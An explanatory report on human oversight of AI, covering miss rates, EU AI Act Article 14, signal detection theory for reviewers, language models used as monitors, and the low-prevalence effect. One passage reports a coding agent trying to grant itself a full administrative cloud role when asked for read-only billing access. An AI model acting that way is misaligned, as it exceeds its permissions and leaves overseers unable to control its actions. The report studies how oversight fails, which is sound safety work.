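# How often human overseers miss AI errors, and what that does to oversight guarantees

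## What oversight guarantees assume about the person who checks

Human oversight of an AI system means that one or more people watch what the system does and step in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using AI for a particular task, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked is overseeing AI, and so is a programmer who approves a command before an AI agent runs it. Much of the case for letting such systems act at all depends on how often these people miss errors.

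Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows the developer any command that could modify the system and waits for them to approve or refuse it. In the product's security documentation, Anthropic tells users that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". The approval step ensures only that the developer has a chance to refuse. It prevents a destructive command from running only if the developer recognises the danger, an assumption the documentation leaves unstated.

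Anthropic tested that premise and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused.

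With a sample of that size, chance could move the figure by about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger worry, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them more careless than a developer at work. However, they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts, so it had a reason to welcome a low number. But even if real developers stopped dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, nearly half of those commands would still run.

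A plainly dangerous command is easier for a person to catch than one that resembles what they asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it. A developer looking at an approval prompt would have seen a command that assigns a role, which is roughly what they had asked for. To refuse it, they would have needed to know, or look up, what that role permits.

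### Misses, escapes and approval rates

The overseer is the person who checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or stop them. "Reviewer" and "checker" mean the same thing. An oversight guarantee is a claim that harm from the system stays below some level because the overseer checks what it does.

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands in a week and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate of errors, *p*, is 1 percent (psychologists call it prevalence). The agent pauses for approval on 800 commands, including 8 of the dangerous ones, so coverage, *q*, is 80 percent. The overseer refuses 6 of the 8 and approves 2. Those 2 are misses, and the miss rate, *m*, is the share of reviewed errors that get through, here 2 in 8, or 25 percent. An approval given without reading also counts as a miss, since the error was on the screen and the log records a review. An escape is an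 error that gets past every check, whether the overseer missed it or never saw it. There are 4 escapes here, the 2 misses and the 2 dangerous commands that never produced a prompt. If the overseer also refuses 5 harmless commands, those are false alarms.

An overseer who reviews 80 percent of dangerous commands and catches three quarters of those still lets 40 percent of all dangerous commands run. A product description that gives the catch rate but omits the share reviewed is accurate but not very useful.

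People also easily mistake the approval rate for a miss rate. The overseer in the example approves 789 of 800 prompts, or 98.6 percent, while a perfect overseer would approve 99 percent and one who never read anything would approve 100. When errors are rare, careful and careless reviewers approve almost the same share of prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. Anthropic's comparison with plans is somewhat better evidence, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a developer may reject a plan that has no errors because they prefer another approach. The planted-command study avoids this problem because the experimenters knew where the error was.

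### Three strengths of claim

People who appeal to human oversight may be claiming quite different things.

An absolute guarantee that a person will catch every AI error holds only if that person checks all of the AI's output and misses nothing. A single miss refutes the guarantee, and no finite run of successful checks can prove it.

An operator might make a quantified claim, such as that its reviewers stop at least 95 percent of dangerous commands of a certain kind at a certain workload. Others can test this claim. The conditions are part of it because how often fresh reviewers miss obvious errors may be a poor guide to how often tired reviewers miss subtle ones.

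An unquantified claim is that oversight lowers risk by some unstated amount. Even this can be false, because overseers cause harm as well as prevent it. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own. A false alarm in a coding session wastes a few minutes, but a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may hurt the patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong one. Oversight can also add risk indirectly, since an organisation may deploy a doubtful system that it would otherwise have kept switched off, because a person will be checking. Total risk could then rise even if oversight lowers the risk of each use.

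How strong a claim an arrangement needs depends mostly on how much harm one escape would do and what other safeguards exist. For approval before an irreversible action, such as deleting a production database, one escape is enough to cause the full harm. If the approval prompt is the only barrier, the operator needs something close to the absolute claim, and the coding study gives no reason to think people can meet that standard. A quantified claim is enough only if dangerous requests are very few or something else limits the damage. With a miss rate of 5 percent and ten dangerous requests a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 percent, assuming misses are independent. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though these are the cases in which the person has to be most reliable. The recommendation may be right,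 since its automated check also lets some dangerous commands through.

When people review individual decisions, such as those on loans or job applications, an oversight guarantee needs to state how often they miss errors. Each error affects one applicant and can sometimes be corrected on appeal, so a miss rate above zero may be tolerable. But without a number, nobody can tell whether reviewers miss one wrong refusal in a hundred or one in two.

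Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, where developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Someone who reviews a sample each month can miss many individual errors and still notice that the error rate has doubled, provided they miss errors at a steady rate. This reviewer needs a numerical estimate of the error rate more than they need to catch any particular error.

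A claim that a person checks the AI's output, with no figure for how many errors that person misses, is usually enough only when the overseer is an extra layer behind other controls. Even then, a figure is needed once someone includes the overseer in a risk calculation.

The overseer's task matters as well as the stakes. In handover, as Gaube and colleagues call it, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the system keeps running and the overseer has to notice that an output is inadequate. Synergy, where the person and system together do better than either alone, is the most demanding. The overseer must catch the errors and also leave the correct outputs alone, so both misses and false alarms count against the guarantee.

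### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended up to 27 July 2026). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to put in place.

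The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, while researchers tend to use the term for following an automated recommendation against other available evidence. Awareness is a modest requirement, because an overseer who knows about automation bias can still approve a faulty output.

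This is an unquantified claim. "Prevent" alone would have been close to an absolute claim, but the legislators wrote "aim to prevent or minimise", and the article does not set a share of errors that overseers have to catch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter reading, in which the word "effectively" in the first paragraph sets a threshold, so the measures must actually be capable of reducing risk to some minimum degree. On that reading, a provider could satisfy every item in paragraph four and still fall short because its overseers miss most errors. The article does not specify where the threshold lies, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to work it out.

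The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The rule implies that one checker may miss a false match, but it contains no estimate of how many two checkers will miss, which depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones. There is also a large exemption, because EU or national law may set the requirement aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone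 losing their liberty.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, postponed it along with the neighbouring rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in section 2. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as those under Annex I.

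Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one such standard, on quality management. Providers preparing for Article 14 therefore have no harmonised standard for how well an overseer should perform. There is also no settled way to check compliance; *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments.

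### Whether people can do what the rules assume

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this oversight, but he argued that the evidence suggests they cannot. If so, the policies may be worse than useless, because a reviewer's presence lends legitimacy to a flawed system. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do so. The assumption has kept spreading since. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds human review becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector rules as well, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

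Sterz and colleagues set out the objection to human oversight fairly before they answer it. People rely too much on automated outputs and so miss the wrong ones. They also override accurate outputs because they distrust the system or are overconfident in their own judgement. Training and confidence scores have helped in some studies but not in others. It is also odd that developers often build such systems to improve on human judgement and then appoint the same humans to supervise them. But Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and a growing understanding of what helps them do so, and they call the record mixed.

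Their reply is that critics and legislators alike have been arguing about effective oversight without a definition of it. They propose four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would avert it.
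- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the condition fails.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting duty or ill will gets in the way.

Each condition comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the context. The four conditions only partly match Article 14. Its powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and its provisions on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, but little in the text corresponds directly to intentions. Sterz and colleagues also find it strange that the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and several other biases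 can do similar damage. They add that it omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as much as its outputs.

Applied to the coding agent, the scheme separates two failures that look the same in a log. The 1,053 testers had causal power, since they could refuse the planted command. The command was clearly dangerous, so most professionals who read it with care would presumably have known enough to refuse it. The testers who approved it probably failed to pay attention, but the study recorded only whether they approved, so its data can't distinguish an unread prompt from a misjudged one. With the billing role, an attentive and well-meaning developer could approve the command simply because they did not know what the role allowed. Reading prompts more diligently would help with the first problem but do rather little for the second.

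Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, an overseer who could not have known that an output was faulty is not responsible for letting it pass, regardless of the terms of use. Gaube and colleagues similarly worry that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

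Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight are a good answer to anyone who thinks human oversight must always fail. They are a weaker answer to Green's complaint that institutions rely on overseers without checking whether they can do the job. Sterz and colleagues say what an effective overseer needs, but expressly leave open how much of it is enough in a given setting. A bank could conclude that its loan reviewers satisfy all four conditions and be wrong about the most important one, epistemic access, because lacking it feels much like having it to the reviewer. Whether reviewers notice errors in practice is an empirical question, so Green's demand for evidence first still stands. The two positions are closer than they look, since Sterz and colleagues themselves warn against writing effective oversight into law before anyone has made clear what it is.

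The methods for studying how often overseers miss errors are older than today's AI systems. During the Second World War, researchers in Britain began to study why radar operators missed faint echoes on long watches. In the 1950s, signal detection theory, which also grew out of radar, gave psychologists a way to separate how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how ready the observer is to report one. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, with skills that fade from lack of use. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied signal detection theory to the oversight of AI, treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal the overseer has to detect.

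## Modelling the overseer as a detector

Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. Suppose an AI system proposes loan refusals, and a reviewer at the bank checks each one before it goes out. Some refusals are faulty, for instance because the system misread the applicant's income. The theory represents the reviewer's suspicion after reading the file as a single number, *x*. Faulty refusals usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but a sound refusal may look odd because the applicant has an unusual job, and a faulty one may look ordinary.

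Over many cases, *x* therefore follows two overlapping distributions, one for sound outputs and one for faulty ones. In the standard version of the theory, both are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, with the curve for faulty outputs further to the right. The reviewer objects whenever *x* exceeds a threshold. Wherever the reviewer sets the threshold, some faulty outputs will fall below it and some sound ones above it, because the curves overlap.

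Besides a miss or a false alarm, a review can end in a hit, where the reviewer objects to a faulty output, or a correct rejection, where the reviewer lets a sound one through. Psychologists call the last outcome a rejection because the reviewer rejects the idea that something is wrong. Two rates can describe all four outcomes, because every faulty output leads to either a hit or a miss, and every sound one leads to either a false alarm or a correct rejection.

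Wixted's encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) stresses that errors reflect what the observer really perceived on that occasion, distorted by noise. A reviewer who passes a faulty refusal may have read it properly and seen nothing wrong, without guessing or losing attention.

### Computing d′ and c

Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer's objections are unrelated to the faults. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a c of zero is neutral, one with a positive c needs more evidence before objecting, and one with a negative c needs less.

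Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate determine both numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who objects to 84 percent of faulty refusals and 16 percent of sound ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. The formulas can also be inverted to get the error rates from d′ and c. If Φ(*y*) is the share of the standard normal curve below *y*, the miss rate is Φ(c − d′/2) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−c − d′/2).

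Wixted compares that performance with that of a second person, whose hit rate is 98 percent and false-alarm rate 50 percent. Both have a d′ of 2, so they can tell faulty items from sound ones equally well, but the second has a lower threshold for calling an item faulty, with a c of about −1. With equal numbers of faulty and sound items, the first person is right 84 percent of the time and the second 74 percent. A bank would prefer the first if it ranked its reviewers by accuracy and the second if it ranked them by misses, although an instruction to be more or less cautious might be enough to make either perform like the other.

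Published values of c may not be comparable because there are two conventions for measuring it. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* measures the threshold from the centre of the sound curve instead of from the midpoint between the two curves. In its example, an observer with 47 hits in 60 and 21 false alarms in 60 has a d′ of 1.17 and a c of 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, the same observer has a c of −0.20 and is, if anything, slightly too ready to object.

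### Where the threshold should be

An ideal reviewer would set the threshold to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Suppose a miss costs C_M, a false alarm costs C_F and a correct decision costs nothing. Having read the file, the reviewer gives the output a probability P of being faulty. Letting it through then has an expected cost of P × C_M, and objecting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_F. Objecting is cheaper when

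P / (1 − P) > C_F / C_M

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds before reading, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L. This ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the output were faulty than if it were sound, or the height of the faulty curve at *x* divided by the height of the sound one. So the reviewer should object when

L > (1 − *p*)/*p* × C_F/C_M

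For two normal curves of equal width, with *x* measured from the midpoint, L is e to the power d′*x*. Taking logarithms gives the ideal threshold:

c = [ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) + ln(C_F/C_M)] / d′

Rare errors push the threshold up, and costly misses push it down. With d′ held at 2, the formula gives these results:

| Base rate of errors | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Objections that are correct |
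|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 74% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | 16% | 16% | 5% |

The reviewer in the third row misses 90 percent of faults, despite being as able as the one in the first row and making the best possible use of the evidence. Among 10,000 refusals, of which 100 are faulty, a reviewer with the high threshold catches about 10 faulty ones, misses 90 and wrongly objects to 5 sound ones, which makes 95 mistakes. Somebody who never objected would make 100. With a neutral threshold, the reviewer would miss only 16 but would wrongly object to about 1,570, so the high threshold is better if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

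If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the two terms in the formula almost cancel and misses fall back to about 16 percent. The reviewer now objects to nearly 1,700 of the 10,000 refusals, and only about 1 objection in 20 is correct. On the stated costs, this still cuts the total by roughly two thirds compared with no review. But the bank has to pay for 1,700 reconsiderations, and it needs reviewers who will keep objecting despite being wrong so often.

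An operator who promises fewer misses than this must accept even more false alarms. At the same d′ of 2, a miss rate of 5 percent comes with a false-alarm rate of 36 percent, and a miss rate of 1 percent means objecting to 63 percent of sound outputs. Holding both rates to 5 percent takes a d′ of about 3.3, and holding both to 1 percent takes about 4.7. If a less able reviewer has a d′ of 1, 1 percent of outputs contain errors, and misses and false alarms count equally, the ideal threshold is so high that the reviewer should practically never object.

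Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs are lopsided, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as the formula prescribes. In some experiments, the effects of base rate and payoff do not simply add up, and the threshold drifts within a session. He notes that airport screeners and radiologists face the hardest version of the problem, because misses are serious, which calls for a low threshold, but targets are rare, which calls for a high one. The formula is therefore a benchmark for what an overseer of given ability could achieve, and experiments are needed to find out how people behave when errors are rare.

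### Why a miss rate needs a false-alarm rate

A miss rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct work, because someone who objects to everything misses nothing. In Anthropic's test of its approval prompts, 13.6 percent of the testers refused a planted dangerous command. If they would also have refused 13.6 percent of harmless commands, their d′ was zero and the approval step was worthless. If they would have refused only one harmless command in a thousand, their d′ was about 2 and their threshold was very high, with a c of about 2.1. That threshold would be close to ideal if dangerous commands were rare and approving one were no worse than refusing a harmless one. In that case, the testers' mistake would have been to treat the two outcomes as equally bad, and changing their incentives or instructions might have helped a lot.

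*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how a high catch rate can mislead. The paper analyses more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets in which people received AI advice on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When wrong advice contradicted a person's first judgement, the person rejected it 80 percent of the time. However, people also rejected 66 percent of the correct advice that contradicted them. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, so people mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

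The 80 percent also leaves out the wrong advice that people already agreed with. The AI gave wrong advice in about 23 percent of all cases, but that advice contradicted the person in only 13 percent of all cases. If nobody who already agreed changed their mind, people accepted about 55 percent of all the wrong advice and rejected about 18 percent of the correct advice, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.8.

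Experts did a little better in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), where they were told to verify an AI system's scores for teaching videos and not copy them. The twelve experts had teaching experience and did not know that the researchers had replaced some scores with wrong ones. They rated how far they agreed with each score, and from these ratings the researchers computed an "area under the curve" of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong score draws more disagreement than a randomly chosen sound one. If the distributions for wrong and sound scores are normal and equally wide, 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. A reviewer with that sensitivity and a neutral threshold misses 30 percent of errors and objects to 30 percent of sound outputs.

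These tasks differ a good deal from reviewing loans or commands, and d′ depends heavily on the task. Still, they suggest that a d′ of 2 is a generous assumption for an untested overseer.

### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

To count hits and false alarms at all, someone has to know which outputs were faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, find the theory straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs. An output is inaccurate if it fails to match the facts, and the reviewer's task is to spot the mismatch. (Even then the facts may never arrive. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but seldom whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.)

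Detection of unfairness is harder to measure, because whoever evaluates the overseer must first choose a standard of fairness. If the bank's system approves 60 percent of applicants from one district and 40 percent from another, it is unfair by a standard that requires equal approval rates. It may still be fair by a standard that requires the same decision for applicants with the same finances, if finances differ between the districts. A reviewer who objects to refusals in the second district will score hits under the first standard and false alarms under the second, so the calculated d′ changes with the standard even though the reviewer's behaviour does not. A claim that overseers catch unfair decisions is therefore too vague to test unless the standard is specified. Overseers who have not been told which standard to use may also each apply their own.

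A single output also contains too little evidence to be judged by some standards. One refusal, for example, cannot show that approval rates differ between districts. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring fairness between groups as a longer-term task that uses aggregate data. The theory can still apply, but the overseer must classify a month of decisions as sound or faulty instead of a single decision.

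An experiment described by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests that people can be very poor at detecting unfair AI systems. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that had not been programmed for fairness as one that had. Equal rates of objection imply a d′ of about zero for telling the two systems apart. This counts against the idea that a person in the loop will notice which kind of system they have been given. It doesn't prove that the professionals failed to notice individual unfair recommendations, since even a discriminatory system presumably gives a lot of unobjectionable advice.

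### What moves d′ and what moves c

Langer and colleagues sort the influences on an overseer into those of the task, the system and the person, and any of them may change sensitivity (d′), the threshold (c) or both. Raising d′ can reduce misses without adding false alarms, whereas lowering c alone reduces misses but adds false alarms. Warning overseers not to rely too much on the system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act envisages, seems more likely to change their threshold than their sensitivity.

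Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. They say that to monitor successfully, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly.

The information available to the overseer limits how much the other factors can help. When an approval prompt does not show what a cloud role permits, as in the billing case, the curves for dangerous and harmless requests overlap almost completely. Hidden, delayed or scattered information has a similar effect. Logs, uncertainty estimates and access to the system's inputs can help.

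Whether an overseer notices an error depends on the interface, the time available, and the overseer's attention and training. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Decision Systems*, participants in two online experiments checked information that an AI system had extracted. What they learned before the task and how the information was laid out on the screen both affected how well they detected errors, and an operator can easily change either.

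Training can raise d′, at least in a related task. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that analysts' d′ for telling AI-generated pictures from real ones rose by 0.36 after training. Their threshold moved by only 0.12 towards answering "AI", which could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the training merely taught them to give that answer more often, even though it used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. For a reviewer with a neutral threshold and a d′ of 1, a gain of 0.36 would cut misses from 31 to 25 percent. However, the gain may not carry over from spotting generated images to spotting mistakes in an AI's work.

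The threshold most clearly affects interpretation, which Gaube and colleagues say depends on the overseer's prior beliefs, experience and support, and on the perceived downsides of errors and interventions. They recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past outcomes. Organisations also influence the threshold unintentionally. If a bank measures its reviewers by the number of files they clear, each objection has a downside for the reviewer, and the formula for the ideal threshold predicts that a rational reviewer will object less.

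### When the overseer is a language model

The same measures work for automated overseers. AI agents often hand over their results with a procedural trace, a written account of the steps they reportedly took. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long and confident trace leads overseers to approve bad work, using five large language models as the overseers. No person judged any of the recommendations, so the results are not evidence about human reviewers.

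The models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements in 19 tasks, giving 4,551 usable judgements. Half the recommendations were right and half broke exactly one requirement, and the models were always shown a customer review that revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues gave the models no trace, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a trace stating that the requirement in question had been verified. They also varied whether each customer review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it was about.

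The fear was misplaced for this task, as the models caught at least 99 percent of the errors on average at every level of trace. But without labels on the evidence, false alarms on good work rose from 39 percent with no trace to 60 percent with the two most detailed ones. The models had become more suspicious, with c moving from −0.94 to −1.58, but not less able to tell good work from bad, with d′ going from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy still fell from 80 to 70 percent, so that score alone would have wrongly suggested a loss of ability.

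The finding about sensitivity is weaker than the one about the threshold. When an overseer catches every error, z of the hit rate is infinite, so researchers have to apply a correction that depends on the number of trials. The difference between a d′ of 2.4 and one of 2.7 is the difference between missing about four errors in 285 and missing none. We can conclude only that the traces did not make the models miss obvious errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result might be different for errors the evidence does not reveal.

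Labelling the evidence cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Without labels, about 60 percent of the reasons for wrongly rejecting good work were that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when labels were added. More detailed traces still led three of the five models to reject more good work, but had little effect on the other two, both from Anthropic.

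Chen and colleagues calculate that moving from no trace to a detailed one is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, assuming half of all recommendations are faulty. If 1 percent were faulty, the same miss and false-alarm rates would require a miss to be roughly 1,500 times as harmful. It is unclear whether a detailed trace would also make human reviewers more suspicious. Studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI give some reason to expect it would make them less so.

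### Where the model strains

Signal detection theory in its simplest form assumes one decision about one possible fault, but a long report may contain several. A reviewer who finds one of three faults and sends the report back scores a hit, yet if the system corrects only that fault, the other two remain. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against inflated hit rates of this kind by checking whether each rejection named the requirement that was broken, and 98 percent did. Few records of human review allow the same check.

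Document length creates a second difficulty, because each passage is another chance for a false alarm. If a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold for each passage, and their judgements are independent, they will object to at least one passage in 97 percent of sound 20-passage reports. Reducing that to 16 percent requires a threshold so high that they miss 65 percent of faulty passages. A miss rate measured on short extracts may therefore be far too low for whole documents.

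Some faults are also easier to see than others, and a reviewer who doesn't know which kind is coming has to use one threshold for all of them. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 16 percent. The reviewer then misses 2 percent of blatant faults with a d′ of 3, and half of subtle ones with a d′ of 1. The average miss rate matches neither kind and changes with the mix of faults. Landy discusses versions of the theory in which the faulty curve is wider than the sound one, which fit such mixtures better. These versions need more data, because a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to determine all the quantities.

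Disputed labels can make the measured miss rate too high or too low. Dong and colleagues planted 34 wrong scores, then discarded 8 because expert opinion was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. If all 8 scores had been correct and stayed in the count, a reviewer who really missed 16 percent of errors would have appeared to miss 32 percent. Discarding them was reasonable for the experiment, but the remaining errors were probably easier than those reviewers meet at work, where nobody removes the arguable cases. The person who settled the reference scores had also seen the AI's commentary, so those scores were not independent of the AI.

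Finally, the theory takes the evidence as given, whereas reviewers decide how much of it to gather. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as accumulating evidence until they either have enough to justify stepping in or give up. A reviewer who approves half of all outputs unread and reviews the other half with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold misses 58 percent of errors overall and objects to 8 percent of sound outputs. Those rates give a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 0.8, which describes a mediocre and rather lenient reviewer who reads everything. An operator who relied on these figures might pay for training when the real problem is that half the outputs go unread. Records of what the reviewer opened, and for how long, would help to distinguish the two cases.

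## Allowing for rare errors

The formula for the ideal threshold implies that a reviewer who minds missed errors and false alarms equally should object less readily as errors become rarer. People behave similarly without the formula, missing a larger share of what they are looking for when it becomes rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors in a test where half the outputs are faulty will therefore probably catch a smaller share at work, where few outputs are faulty.

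Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools among overlapping objects in imitation X-ray images of luggage. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They made hardly any false alarms.

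A member of the same research group described a later version, with guns and knives, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers missed about 20 percent of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40 percent when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. The weapons were the same, so they were no harder to recognise in the second set, but tiredness could explain part of the difference because 1,000 bags take much longer to search.

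In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) made targets gradually more and less common in waves over 1,000 trials, and people's decision criterion followed the waves. Tiredness cannot explain this result, because it would only have built up over the trials.

### The pooled evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between a condition with targets on 1 to 30 percent of trials and one with targets on 40 to 60 percent. The paper put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. Researchers usually call a *g* above 0.8 large.

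For the criterion, *g* was −1.80. This is the medium-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence one, so the negative sign means people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect runs from −2.14 to −1.46. The prediction interval, for the effect a new study might find, runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so almost any new study should find a shift in the same direction, but some could find a very small one.

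The 1.80 can't go directly into the formula for the miss rate, because *g* is measured in standard deviations, not units of c. If reviewers' criteria varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, c would shift by 0.54. That shift would raise the miss rate of a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold from 16 percent of errors to 32 percent.

For sensitivity, *g* was 0.13 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). This interval includes zero, so there is no reliable sign that rarity makes people worse at telling targets from other things. The prediction interval is wide (−0.66 to 0.92), so single studies may well find a change in either direction.

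The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, and a statistical test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). Small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, in which case −1.80 overstates the shift. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation, and they doubt that any missing results would overturn the effect. They are probably right that the effect would remain, since the average is so far from zero. But they left out more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their inclusion criteria, because the original papers did not give enough data.

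### Demanding more evidence and stopping sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect with two thresholds. The criterion is how much evidence a searcher needs before deciding that an object is a target. The quitting threshold is how long they search before deciding that no target is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. A programmer checking a long code change could miss a fault by reading the faulty line and letting it pass, or by stopping before reaching it.

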